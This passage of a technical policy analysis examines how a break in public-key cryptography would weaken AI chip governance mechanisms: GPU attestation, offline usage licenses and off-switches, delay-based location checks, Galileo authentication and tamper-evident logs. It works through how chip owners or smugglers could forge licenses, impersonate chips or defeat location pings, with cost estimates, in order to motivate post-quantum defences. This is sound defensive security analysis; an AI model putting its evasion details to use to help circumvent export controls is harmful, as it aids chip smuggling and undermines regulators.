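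The processor's attestation may be weaker than the GPU's. Intel's published format for TDX quotes uses ECDSA on P-256, the curve that Valsorda suspects is broken or badly weakened. AMD signs its reports on P-384, but the certificates above them in the chain use 4096-bit RSA. A server with an Intel processor and an H100 could lose its processor's attestation while the GPU's remained sound. A meter on the GPU might still work in that case, but a PAL\*M quote would not.

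### How forgery might come to light

Since a forged report's signature is valid, a regulator would have to look for contradictions with other evidence.

Duplicate identities are one sign of impersonation. If an adversary uses the identity of another company's chip, the regulator may receive reports from two places under the same certificate. Together, the reports might show more than 744 hours of use in a 31-day month, which is impossible for one chip. But a company that impersonates its own chips can avoid duplicates by blocking the real chips' reports.

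The manufacturer's register should catch most invented chips, provided that the verifier compares the chip's public key with the one Nvidia recorded. A revocation check is not enough. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* documents the results that the company's verifier returns, including a certificate status of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Under the usual internet standard, "good" may mean only that nobody has revoked a certificate with that serial number, so a forged certificate that copied a real serial number could pass. The register can't expose an adversary who has recovered a real chip's private key, because the public key will match.

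Power records provide a check that doesn't depend on the chips' keys. At full load, 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. If the chips' reports show them idle for 60% of the month but the site's power use never drops, the regulator has good reason to inspect. If a site submits reports from chips that don't exist, it will use too little power for the work it declared. Baker and colleagues propose using analog sensors, such as power meters, to test whether a site's declared computing adds up to the expected total, along with secured computers that rerun some of the declared work.

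Power readings are less precise than a working meter on each chip. They can expose a large discrepancy, but a company may be able to attribute a small one to cooling or other equipment on the site. They are also weak evidence of whether a chip was training a permitted model or a forbidden one. Once the cryptography is broken, a company could also dispute a genuine report that incriminated it by claiming that someone else had forged it.

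### Post-quantum attestation so far

The standards have adopted post-quantum cryptography faster than the documented products. The H100 sets up secure sessions with its driver through SPDM, an industry protocol that devices use to identify themselves, report measurements and agree on keys. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists support for ML-DSA, ML-KEM and SLH-DSA, the signature scheme built from hash functions. According to *Post-quantum security in platform management* by PQShield, which sells post-quantum cryptography for chips, SPDM 1.4 was published in May 2025 and was the first version to offer post-quantum algorithms for both authentication and key exchange.

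Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* still lists an older version, SPDM 1.1, for its network devices, including the recent ConnectX-9 adapter and NVLink 6 switch chip. In December 2025, Nvidia (2025) gave SHA-384 and P-384 as the algorithms for this kind of attestation. Unless Nvidia has added something outside the standard, these parts can't sign reports with a post-quantum algorithm. They are not GPUs, but a verifier may need their reports to check a whole cluster.

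Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that companies can build into their own chips, may bring post-quantum attestation to future processors and GPUs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed it, and its 2.0 design includes circuits for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm. A given AMD, Intel or Nvidia product may not use those circuits, so a buyer would need to ask which algorithm signs the chip's attestation reports and which one certifies the signing key.

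Progress on trusted platform modules (TPMs) is easier to follow. Milburn's *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats* (April 2026) reports that version 1.85 of the TPM specification supports ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Guidance Helps Businesses Verify Quantum-Safe Hardware Claims* says that almost 90 contributors, including people from Intel and Nvidia, worked on a companion profile, PTP 1.07, which defines which of the new functions a TPM must have.

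In August, Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) introduced two post-quantum cryptography (PQC) labels based on that profile. A "PQC-ready" TPM already meets the requirements, while a "PQC-upgradable" TPM doesn't yet meet them but can be securely upgraded by its owner in the field. Like any firmware update, the upgrade process must be quantum-safe.

*Quantum-Ready Hardware May Not Be What It Seems* (Underhill, 2026) quotes a security executive who called readiness "a testable fact" and upgradability "a vendor roadmap promise". The Trusted Computing Group is still updating its certification program to cover the new profile, so for now buyers have to test readiness themselves or rely on the vendor's evidence.

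A server could have a post-quantum TPM and still contain GPUs whose attestation reports an attacker could forge if public-key cryptography broke. The group warns that the "ready" label covers only the TPM, not the rest of the platform. In Nvidia's GB200 switch system, for example, the TPM reports on the software that starts the control computer, while other components attest with their own keys.

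Designers of new GPUs will also have to choose a signature scheme. D'Onghia and Lioy favor hash-based signatures for secure boot but FALCON, a lattice-based scheme, for attestation, where a device may have to sign often and quickly. FALCON signatures are 666 to 1,280 bytes long, compared with 96 for ECDSA on P-384. FALCON also needs floating-point hardware that some small security processors lack. NIST had not yet published the FALCON standard when D'Onghia and Lioy wrote.

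For GPUs already in use, the hardest part of switching to post-quantum attestation may be enrollment. Even if a firmware update could give a chip a post-quantum attestation key, someone would still have to certify that the new key belonged to that chip. If the chip proved this with its old identity key, the certificate would be reliable only if Nvidia issued it before anyone could recover the old key. After that, an impostor could use the recovered key to make the same request, and an inspector might have to read the new public key from the chip in person.

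## Forged usage licenses and off-switch authorizations

With usage licensing, the authorizer signs a license and the chip checks it, the reverse of attestation, where the chip signs a report and a regulator checks it. CNAS proposed licenses for cases where an owner has acquired chips in breach of an export agreement or refuses a legally required check. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a firmware update could deliver. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes moving the check into the chip's circuits to make physical attacks harder.

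### Licensing through firmware

A license in the 2024 design is a small signed file containing the ID of the chip it applies to, its own ID, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, or about a week of continuous use on an H100. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they closely track a chip's time in use, which is simple to regulate.

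After secure boot, the chip goes through these steps:

1. It looks in its permanent memory for a license it hasn't used.
2. It checks that the device ID matches its own, that the license ID is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is a reasonable number.
3. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
4. It records the license ID as used and adds the allowance to its usage meter.
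5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license, and it refuses to compute until it has one.

The approach is called offline licensing because the chip can do all this without a network connection. The owner of an isolated data center could email a list of device IDs to the regulator and load the licenses by hand.

### An off-switch in the circuits

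In the firmware design, an attacker who physically disables either the meter or the halting mechanism has an unrestricted chip. The 2025 design instead uses thousands of security blocks scattered across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops performing it when its allowance runs out. Petrie calls this a dead man's switch. The chip has to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

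Each block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block then generates a random 128-bit nonce. The chip collects the nonces, the owner sends them to the authorizer, and the authorizer signs a license for each. The block checks the signature with its own elliptic-curve circuit and a public key in mask ROM, memory whose contents are part of the circuit pattern. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance.

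A compact circuit for checking these signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 of the roughly 40,000 transistors in a block.

The design is strong against physical attack. The blocks store no secrets, so an attacker gains nothing by scanning them. To use the chip without a license, the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. Petrie is mainly concerned with a covert project with a budget of around $1 billion, but also considers states that may know of secret weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

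### One key for every chip

A public-key break does more damage to licensing than to attestation. Each chip attests with its own key, so an owner who recovers chip 4417's key can lie only about chip 4417. In a simple licensing scheme, by contrast, every chip accepts licenses from the same authorizer, and whoever recovers the authorizer's private key can license the whole fleet. At a million dollars per key, licensing 10,000 chips costs $1 million, against $10 billion for impersonating them one by one. (Recovering the manufacturer's root key would do similar damage to attestation, but a regulator can replace the root key on its own servers. The computer that checks a license is a chip in the adversary's building.)

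The adversary also doesn't have to own the chips. It could sell forged licenses to buyers of smuggled chips who could not recover the key themselves.

Thousands of redundant blocks don't protect against forged authorizations if they all trust the same key. A physical attacker has to defeat each circuit separately, but a forger only has to sign more nonces. An ordinary processor core can make tens of thousands of elliptic-curve signatures a second. Forging authorizations for 100,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would require 100 million signatures, which would take one core about an hour.

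The 2024 paper doesn't specify a signature algorithm, and the 2025 paper specifies ECDSA but not a curve. Since the design depends on small circuits, an engineer might well pick a short curve such as P-256, which Valsorda suspects is already weak. Both designs fail outright after a public-key break if they use RSA or any elliptic curve.

### What the safeguards still do

Petrie included several safeguards against misuse of licenses. Most of them remain useful after a break, but not against a forger.

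**Device IDs, license IDs and nonces** stop an owner from using one genuine license on many chips or many times on one chip. An owner who can forge signatures doesn't need to reuse licenses, because it can read each chip's device ID, choose the next license ID and sign a new license with any allowance it wants. In the 2025 design, it signs the nonces that the blocks have just produced.

A forger could also exploit license IDs, much as they could exploit version numbers in forged firmware. If a chip in the 2024 design accepted a forged license with the highest possible ID, it would reject every genuine license after that, so an adversary who could load a file onto a rival's chips could disable them permanently.

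The memory that records used licenses limits how long a chip can run, even on forged licenses. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in fuses, which an attacker can't reset, but warns that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. Suppose each license uses up one of 100 bits, and the firmware rejects allowances above 10^15 cycles. The chip could then run for less than two years in total. But the limit applies equally to honest owners, so a regulator would probably set it near the chip's expected working life, which would give a forger nearly full use of the chip.

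**Signatures from several regulators** do little to stop a forger, as with firmware updates. Petrie suggests requiring, for example, two-thirds of the approved regulators to sign each license. But if all the signatures use the same breakable scheme, requiring k of them only multiplies the attacker's work by k. With nine regulators, six would have to sign, so the one-time cost of forging licenses for the whole fleet would rise from $1 million to $6 million.

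Requiring signatures from several regulators helps much more if some of them use post-quantum signatures. If six of nine regulators must sign, four using post-quantum signatures are enough, because the adversary can then forge at most five signatures. The chip would have to support both kinds of signature.

Some multiparty schemes require an adversary to break only one key. In threshold signing, each party holds a share of one private key, and together they produce a single ordinary signature. The chip has to store only one public key, but an adversary who can break the signature scheme can compute the complete private key from it, no matter how many parties hold shares.

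**Separate keys for each batch of chips** limit the damage, but they help mainly when recovering a key is very expensive or slow. If a million chips share one key, a $1 million recovery costs the adversary $1 per chip. With batches of 10,000, it costs $100 per chip, which is still trivial beside the price of an AI chip. Batch keys are also awkward to combine with mask ROM, since all chips made with the same masks contain the same key, so each new key requires a changed mask. The factory could instead write a different key into each chip's fuses, but Petrie prefers mask ROM because it leaves less room for accidental or deliberate misconfiguration.

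### Replacing the authorizer's key

In the 2024 design, the manufacturer can use a firmware update to replace the regulator's public key. This works even after a break if the chip verifies firmware with a signature scheme that is still secure, such as a post-quantum one. If the firmware signature is also breakable, the adversary can forge either licenses or firmware that doesn't require them.

As with other key changes, the regulator has to switch to the new key while the old one is still safe, because an owner who can forge licenses under the old key has no reason to install the new one.

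An owner who stockpiled 50 weekly licenses could put off the update for almost a year. Petrie proposes that regulators issue more licenses only after receiving attested evidence that the chip has used its earlier ones, but that evidence is only as reliable as the chip's attestation key.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a variant that keeps the license provider's public key in memory nobody can modify, so the provider could not replace the key if it became unsafe.

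The mask ROM in the 2025 design has the same problem in every block. Petrie allows for more than one public key in the ROM, but a spare key would not help much, because the blocks in the main design have no permanent memory. They can't record that the authorizer has revoked the old key, so they would go on accepting licenses forged with it. Petrie also sketches a block with antifuses, which a chip can write once and never erase. These could record a revocation, but writing to them requires a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker may be able to disable the source. After a break, the authorizer can regain control only by replacing the chips.

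Petrie's calculations assume a chip will need licenses for about five years. Anyone who puts an elliptic-curve key into mask ROM is relying on the curve to stay secure for at least that long after the last chip leaves the factory.

### Comparing licenses with use

To the authorizer, a chip running on a forged license looks the same as one running on a genuine license. The forged signature passes the chip's check, and neither design requires the chip to report which license it accepted. The authorizer knows only which licenses it issued, so it has to look for chips that have done more work than those licenses allow.

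In the 2024 design, an inspector could detect some forged licenses by checking their IDs. If the regulator has issued chip 4417 with licenses 1 to 52, but the chip's memory shows that the last one used was number 60, someone has forged at least one license. A careful forger would avoid this by replacing license 52 with a forgery that has the same number but a much larger allowance. To catch that, the inspector would also need the chip to keep a permanent count of all the cycles it has ever run, and would compare that count with the total the regulator had authorized. The inspector would have to read these values on site, because a remote report might be forged, and would have to be sure that the chip was running genuine firmware.

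The blocks in the 2025 design keep no record once the chip loses power. The best evidence of forgery would be a chip that an inspector finds running when the authorizer has issued it no recent license. This test works better with short licenses. If they last a day, any chip still running two days after its last genuine license is suspicious. But a random nonce doesn't identify the chip that produced it. Unless each request also includes a reliable chip identity, the authorizer's records show how many licenses an owner received but not which chips used them.

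The regulator might notice remotely that an owner has started requesting fewer licenses while the site's power use stays the same. That would be grounds for an unannounced inspection, which Petrie recommends anyway to check for tampering and missing chips.

With a register of chips, inspectors would know where to look. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, June 2026) would let the US Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of each exported AI chip. The amendment, written for the House's annual defense bill, also counts periodic on-site audits as a chip security mechanism.

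None of this works well for smuggled chips. Licensing is attractive mainly because it can stop a chip whose location nobody knows, whereas an inspector has to find the chip first.

### Mixing block designs

In a 2025 paper, Petrie lists quantum computers among the ways an attacker might forge licenses, and proposes putting several kinds of security block on each chip as a defense. Some should use quantum-resistant algorithms, and ideally some should use no cryptography. Petrie sketches one block that relies on a shared key and another that only compares parts of a large stored secret.

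Suppose half of a chip's 10,000 blocks check ECDSA signatures and the other half check post-quantum ones. If ECDSA is broken, a forged license satisfies only the ECDSA half. The other 5,000 blocks stop routing data or adding numbers, which makes the chip useless. The adversary must still physically defeat those 5,000 blocks, rather than all 10,000.

This holds only if the blocks are in the right places. Petrie recommends auditing the chip's layout to confirm that several blocks control every path that data can take. In a mixed design, each path needs several blocks of a kind that still works. Otherwise the adversary could arrange its computation to use only the paths that ECDSA blocks control.

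Post-quantum blocks would be larger. An ML-DSA signature is at least 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 for ECDSA on P-256. Storing one in ordinary on-chip memory would take about 116,000 transistors, nearly three times as many as a whole elliptic-curve block. Across 5,000 blocks, that memory would use only about 0.7% of an H100's transistors, so size probably doesn't rule the approach out, even with the checking circuits included. Hash-based signatures are another option. Because nobody can change these blocks after manufacture, using two unrelated post-quantum algorithms would be safer than relying only on lattice-based ones such as ML-DSA.

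The main drawback of mixing may be lower reliability. The chip needs valid licenses of every kind to run, so a design flaw in one kind of block, or the loss of one of the authorizer's keys, could disable every chip in the fleet. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the keys in different places, though more copies also give a thief more opportunities to steal one.

### Precedents and progress

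O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a licensing system already in commercial use. Intel sold Xeon server processors with some features inactive, and customers could pay to turn them on. According to TechSpot, these features included accelerators for encryption and data analysis. The owner loaded a key certificate into the processor, which used it to check each license file.

Intel seems to have abandoned On Demand. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the company archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documentation from its website. Customers had objected to paying again for circuits they had already bought. On Demand shows that a mass-produced processor can check licenses, and it offered licenses based on metered use. But it controlled optional extras, not the whole processor,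 and its customers had far less to gain from defeating it than a state or a smuggler would.

No AI chip is known to have a comparable license for governance. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) states that offline licensing doesn't exist on current hardware and that nobody can add it to chips that lack certain firmware. In 2024 Petrie was more hopeful about the H100. Nvidia's public documentation suggested that the chip had the necessary security features, and Petrie estimated that a robust version of offline licensing might take six months to develop. It was unclear how much spare memory the H100 has for recording used licenses.

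*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, three of which include offline licensing through firmware. *WADJET* (2026) describes a working prototype of a related component on a programmable chip. Software can reach the prototype's accelerator controls only through a hardware gate, and each command arrives in sealed packets with consecutive sequence numbers. A regulator's license could use a similar gate, though the prototype authorizes individual jobs rather than a period of use.

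US legislation is moving toward tracking chips rather than licensing their use. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee now supports adding a group of chip bills to the year-end defense package. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), one of these bills, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

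An earlier version of that act would have required the Commerce Department to assess mechanisms that slow a chip down or shut it off, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted in a critique. Huizenga's text instead states that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch". That wording wouldn't prevent a manufacturer from adding usage licenses voluntarily. A separate bill does call for kill switches, but it applies to AI models that cost at least $100 million to train, not chips (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*).

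## Location checks when chip signatures can be forged

Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Location verification lets a regulator notice when chips have left the places their owners declared. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared the main methods and favored delay-based verification, which times a chip's replies to landmarks, servers at known locations. GPS is far more precise, but an attacker can fool an ordinary receiver with about $200 of equipment.

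### How a timed check works

A later design document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the IAPS report. A check along these lines would work as follows:

1. The operator places landmarks in countries that import many chips, with more of them near restricted borders. The landmarks ping one another to learn how delay relates to distance in their region.
2. The chip proves its identity to a landmark with a certificate from the manufacturer. Most GPUs can't run the protocol themselves, so the server's main processor runs it and passes on messages that the GPU has signed.
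3. The landmark starts a timer and sends a nonce.
4. The chip signs the nonce, and the server returns the signature.
5. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature. It repeats the exchange about 20 times and keeps the shortest time, since congestion can only lengthen a reply.
6. Several landmarks compare their results to narrow down the region where the chip could be.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. A 10 ms round trip allows at most 5 ms each way, so whatever answered was within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The landmark measures only the total time, including computation, so if the chip takes 1 ms to sign the nonce, the bound grows by 100 km.

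An adversary might also use radio links, which are faster than fiber. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the same 10 ms round trip allows a distance of up to 1,500 km. No signal can travel faster, but IAPS warns that more than half of honest chips might fail a test based on this limit, because internet traffic rarely takes a direct route. A slow reply is therefore weak evidence that a chip is far away. For example, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

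A fast reply can rule out some locations. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a 10 ms reply to a landmark in Singapore could not have come from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away, or from the mainland, which is farther.

Some designs estimate distance from typical internet delays instead of a physical limit. This narrows the region where the chip could be, but an owner with a private fiber line can respond faster than is typical and make the chip appear closer than it is. IAPS estimated that leasing one strand of fiber costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. Adding delay, as a VPN does, only makes a chip look farther away.

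### A nearby substitute

The timing shows that something near the landmark answered. Only the signature shows which chip it was.

Suppose chip 4417 is registered in Singapore but located in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. While its private key is secret, a server in Singapore can't answer for the chip without forwarding the nonce to Shenzhen and waiting for the signature. That adds at least 26 ms over fiber, so a landmark that requires a reply within 10 ms will reject the reply. If the owner has recovered the key, the server in Singapore can sign the nonce itself in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

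If a chip's signatures can be forged, a location check shows only that some device at that location can answer for the chip, not that the chip is there. Measuring from more landmarks wouldn't help, because the substitute device is where it appears to be. One ordinary server could answer for every chip in a data center. Checking 100,000 chips 20 times each takes 2 million signatures, which a single processor core could produce in a few minutes.

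In the later *Location Verification for AI Chips* design, landmarks also sign their distance estimates before sharing them. The system tolerates some dishonest landmarks, but a public-key break could expose all their signing keys at once. The operator can fix this by installing new software on its own servers. A chip that slows down or stops unless someone confirms its location poses a harder problem, because the signed confirmation is in effect a usage license, which the owner could also forge.

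Delay-based verification with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures therefore can't show where a particular chip is. The regulator would still learn roughly where the substitute device was, which might give an inspector somewhere to start.

### Keeping slow signatures out of the timed step

If the chip signs each nonce with a post-quantum algorithm instead, another device can no longer answer in its place. But signing adds to the measured response time, which makes the chip seem farther away. The table gives rough signing times on a PC or server processor. The times for the two post-quantum schemes come from measurements their designers published before NIST standardized the schemes.

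| Reply to the nonce | Time to compute | Distance added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| MAC built from SHA-256 | 0.001 ms | 0.1 km |
| ECDSA signature on P-256 | 0.03 ms | 3 km |
| ML-DSA signature, middle security level | 0.2 ms | 20 km |
| SLH-DSA signature, fast version | 11 ms | 1,100 km |
| SLH-DSA signature, small version | 200 ms | 20,000 km |

A timed reply signed with the small version of SLH-DSA would prove nothing about a chip's location, because the signing delay corresponds to more than 20,000 km, roughly the greatest distance between two places on Earth. ML-DSA looks tolerable, but a chip's security processor may be far slower than a PC. Researchers have measured roughly 6 million processor cycles per ML-DSA signature on a common microcontroller. At 100 MHz, that takes 60 ms, which corresponds to 6,000 km.

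The landmark could subtract the usual signing time, but an owner who got the chip to sign faster than usual could then make the chip appear closer than it is. ML-DSA's signing time also varies, because the algorithm discards unsuitable attempts and starts over. Its signatures are long enough to need two or more network packets, and a delay to any packet delays the whole reply.

**A MAC with a shared key** avoids these problems. The chip answers each nonce with a MAC, using a secret that the factory also gave to the landmark's operator. Computing the MAC adds almost no time to the response, and a substitute in Singapore would again have to wait for the chip in Shenzhen to answer.

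With message authentication codes (MACs), a landmark that holds a chip's secret key could impersonate the chip, as could anyone who broke into the landmark. The operator can limit the damage by deriving a different key for each landmark. A landmark's records also wouldn't convince a government that distrusted its operator. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's research center CSET, recommends that a trusted third party certified by the US Commerce Department run the landmarks and reporting servers. If the checks used MACs, that party would also need to protect the chips' secret keys.

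A MAC followed by a signature provides some of the missing evidence. The chip answers the timed nonces with MACs, then uses a post-quantum key to sign a transcript of the exchange, including the landmark's name, the nonces and the replies. Signing can take a second or more without affecting the distance estimate. The signature lets an outsider confirm that chip 4417 took part, but the outsider still has to trust the landmark's timer, so the landmark should sign the measured times as well.

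In this version, the two sides could use ML-KEM to agree on a fresh secret before the timed step, so they wouldn't need to share one from the factory. The chip would prove its identity with its post-quantum signature. The protocol in the later *Location Verification for AI Chips* already sets up an encrypted connection before sending any pings, so an engineer might only have to change the algorithms in that setup.

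The key for the timed replies must stay inside the AI chip. If the server's main processor holds it, the owner can copy it to a machine near the landmark while the real chip supplies the slow signature from another continent. This attack would work without breaking any cryptography. Forged firmware could also release the key, so both repairs work after a public-key break only if the chip's firmware checks and the enrollment of its new keys remain secure.

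### Identifying a chip without its keys

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a GPU by its physical characteristics during the timed check. Tee and Happel were worried about owners extracting keys from chips, but a reliable fingerprint would make a key recovered by breaking the cryptography just as useless. In small tests, their method recognized the same GPU with up to 100% accuracy. To stop a substitute, the test must also produce answers that the owner can't record in advance or simulate on another machine. It must be quick too, because time spent measuring the fingerprint makes the chip appear farther away.

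An inspector can check a sample of chips in person. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips at a site and has moved 500 of them elsewhere. If the inspector asks to see 60 chips chosen at random from the register, the chance that at least one is missing is about 95%. If the company has moved only 100, the inspector needs to ask for about 300 for the same chance.

The inspector shouldn't rely on a signature to identify each chip, since a cheap circuit board could use a recovered key to forge one. Running a demanding calculation on the chip would expose a board that wasn't a real AI chip. Comparing serial numbers and physical marks with the manufacturer's records would help expose a real chip with a false identity.

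CSET judged that the most practical approach was to use pings and follow up leads with inspections. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios and that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. That comparison wouldn't apply after a public-key break, because pings would miss any owner who forged the replies. Inspectors would then have to find most diverted chips themselves, at a higher cost.

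### Satellite positioning

The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests authenticated satellite signals as another source of evidence for data centers near restricted borders, where pings may not be precise enough. The owner would have to install an antenna, since satellite signals don't reliably reach chips inside a building.

Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a service that authenticates navigation data, OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication), since July 2025. Under the specification published in 2023, each satellite sends short message authentication codes (MACs) with its navigation data and reveals the key about 30 seconds later, too late for anyone to use it in a forgery. Each key hashes to the one before it, in a chain that leads back to a starting key that Galileo signs using ECDSA on P-256 or P-521. Galileo can also broadcast new public keys for checking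 those signatures, and receivers verify the new keys against a Merkle tree root they already store.

After a public-key break:

- The MACs and the chain of keys survive, provided that the receiver has a genuine starting key. Galileo has used 128-bit keys in the chain. A quantum computer performing a billion Grover steps a second would need almost 600 years to find one.
- The signature on the starting key fails. An adversary could create a chain of its own, sign its starting key and broadcast false positions that pass every check. It could also forge the signed notice that makes a receiver switch to a new chain.
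- The Merkle tree survives, so an adversary can't insert a public key of its own. But it doesn't need to, because it can compute the private key that matches Galileo's real one.

The tree stores Galileo's unused public keys only as hashes, so nobody can start to recover a private key until Galileo reveals the matching public key. Changing keys often would therefore help if each recovery took months, but not if it took minutes.

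Post-quantum signatures would be slow to send over this channel. Each Galileo satellite can send only 104 bits of signature data every 30 seconds. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 19,360 bits, which would take one satellite about 93 minutes, compared with 2.5 minutes for an ECDSA signature on P-256. Several satellites could each send part of the signature to reduce the delay. Galileo could perhaps avoid signatures by putting the starting keys of future chains into a Merkle tree, but that would require a new specification and probably new receiver software.

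A more basic weakness for chip governance is that OSNMA authenticates the content of the signals but doesn't prove where a receiver picked them up. A chip owner could make a receiver in China report a position in Malaysia by relaying genuine signals from an antenna there, even with all the cryptography intact. The receiver or chip must then send its position to the regulator. If it signs that message with RSA or an elliptic-curve scheme, a break would let the owner forge the position directly.

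### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a version in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Under the committee's text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion within a year of enactment. The department would choose the method. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that manufacturers could add delay-based checks to chips through a firmware update. Rehman points out that "periodic" inspections could also qualify, even if the owner had time to move chips before each visit.

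In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

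The act was not yet law on December 5, 2026. Faisal reported on December 4 that Congress might within days release the text of the annual defense bill, which may include the act.

The committee's version of the bill calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". An elliptic-curve signature might meet that standard when the bill passes but become forgeable while the chips are still in use. The Commerce Department could reduce this risk by requiring post-quantum chip identities and firmware checks in its rules.

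### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced its monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an optional tool in December 2025. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia would continue its own visits to customers' sites. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) noted that Nvidia had given no start date and cited CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

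It is not entirely clear how the software establishes location. PC Gamer relayed a Reuters report that Nvidia had built a feature that used its chips' confidential computing functions and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also says that Fleet Intelligence uses delay, but Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes no such check. In the guide, customers assign their machines to "Compute Zones", such as a data center or country, and labels chosen by the owner are not evidence of location whether or not signatures can be forged.

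Nvidia gives more detail about the identity check, which the tool runs daily or on demand using the company's usual GPU attestation. If that attestation uses ECDSA on P-384, as seems very likely, a general break of public-key cryptography would let a substitute server pass the identity check and any timing check that relied on it.

Fleet Intelligence supports this attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide says the software also runs on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without attestation. For those chips, the documented service relies on reports from software on the owner's server, so an owner might be able to falsify a chip's identity without breaking any cryptography.

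## Hash-chained logs of chip use

A regulator may need to check how a chip was used months earlier, and by then the chip's owner may have good reason to alter the record, especially if it expects an inspection. A tamper-evident log uses hash functions to make such changes detectable, and a break in public-key cryptography doesn't affect hash functions. But most logs also use signatures, which could be forged after such a break.

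### From a chain to a tree

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Each record includes the fingerprint of the previous one, so a change to the record for March 3 changes every fingerprint after it. The owner can still alter that record and recompute the rest of the chain, which would take an ordinary computer less than a second for a year of daily records. The change can be detected only if someone else kept a later fingerprint, such as the one for March 31.

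Long chains are slow to check. To prove that one report belongs to a chain of a million, the owner may have to supply data for every report that follows it. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Each level of the tree halves the number of fingerprints, so if a company's chips send a million reports a day, 20 levels reduce a day's reports to a single root (2^20 is 1,048,576). An inclusion proof, which shows that a particular report is in the tree, needs one fingerprint per level. With SHA-256, that is 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A proof for a year's log of 365 million reports needs nine more fingerprints.

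### The model: Certificate Transparency

The best-known Merkle logs record website certificates, so that domain owners can notice certificates they never requested. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) set out the original design. Its revision, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

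The log's operator regularly publishes a signed tree head, in which it signs the current root, the number of entries and the time. When the log grows, a consistency proof shows that the new tree contains everything in the old one, unchanged and in the same order.

The company has logged its records for Monday to Thursday and given the regulator the root. It now adds Friday, Saturday and Sunday. The new root is the hash of the old root and a fingerprint that covers the three new days. The company sends that fingerprint as its consistency proof. The regulator hashes it together with the old root and checks that the result matches the new root. If the company had altered Tuesday's record, the new tree would contain a different fingerprint for Monday to Thursday in place of the old root, and the check would fail.

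If the regulator had last checked on Saturday, the proof would contain three fingerprints: one for Monday to Thursday, one for Friday and Saturday, and one for Sunday. The regulator could compute Saturday's root from the first two and the new root from all three. Even for the year's log of 365 million reports, a consistency proof needs at most 30 fingerprints, or 960 bytes.

### What survives a public-key break

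A log answers three questions for a verifier, and each answer depends on something different.

| Question | What the answer depends on | After a public-key break |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed, removed or reordered records since an earlier root? | The hash function, and a copy of that root in independent hands | Survives |
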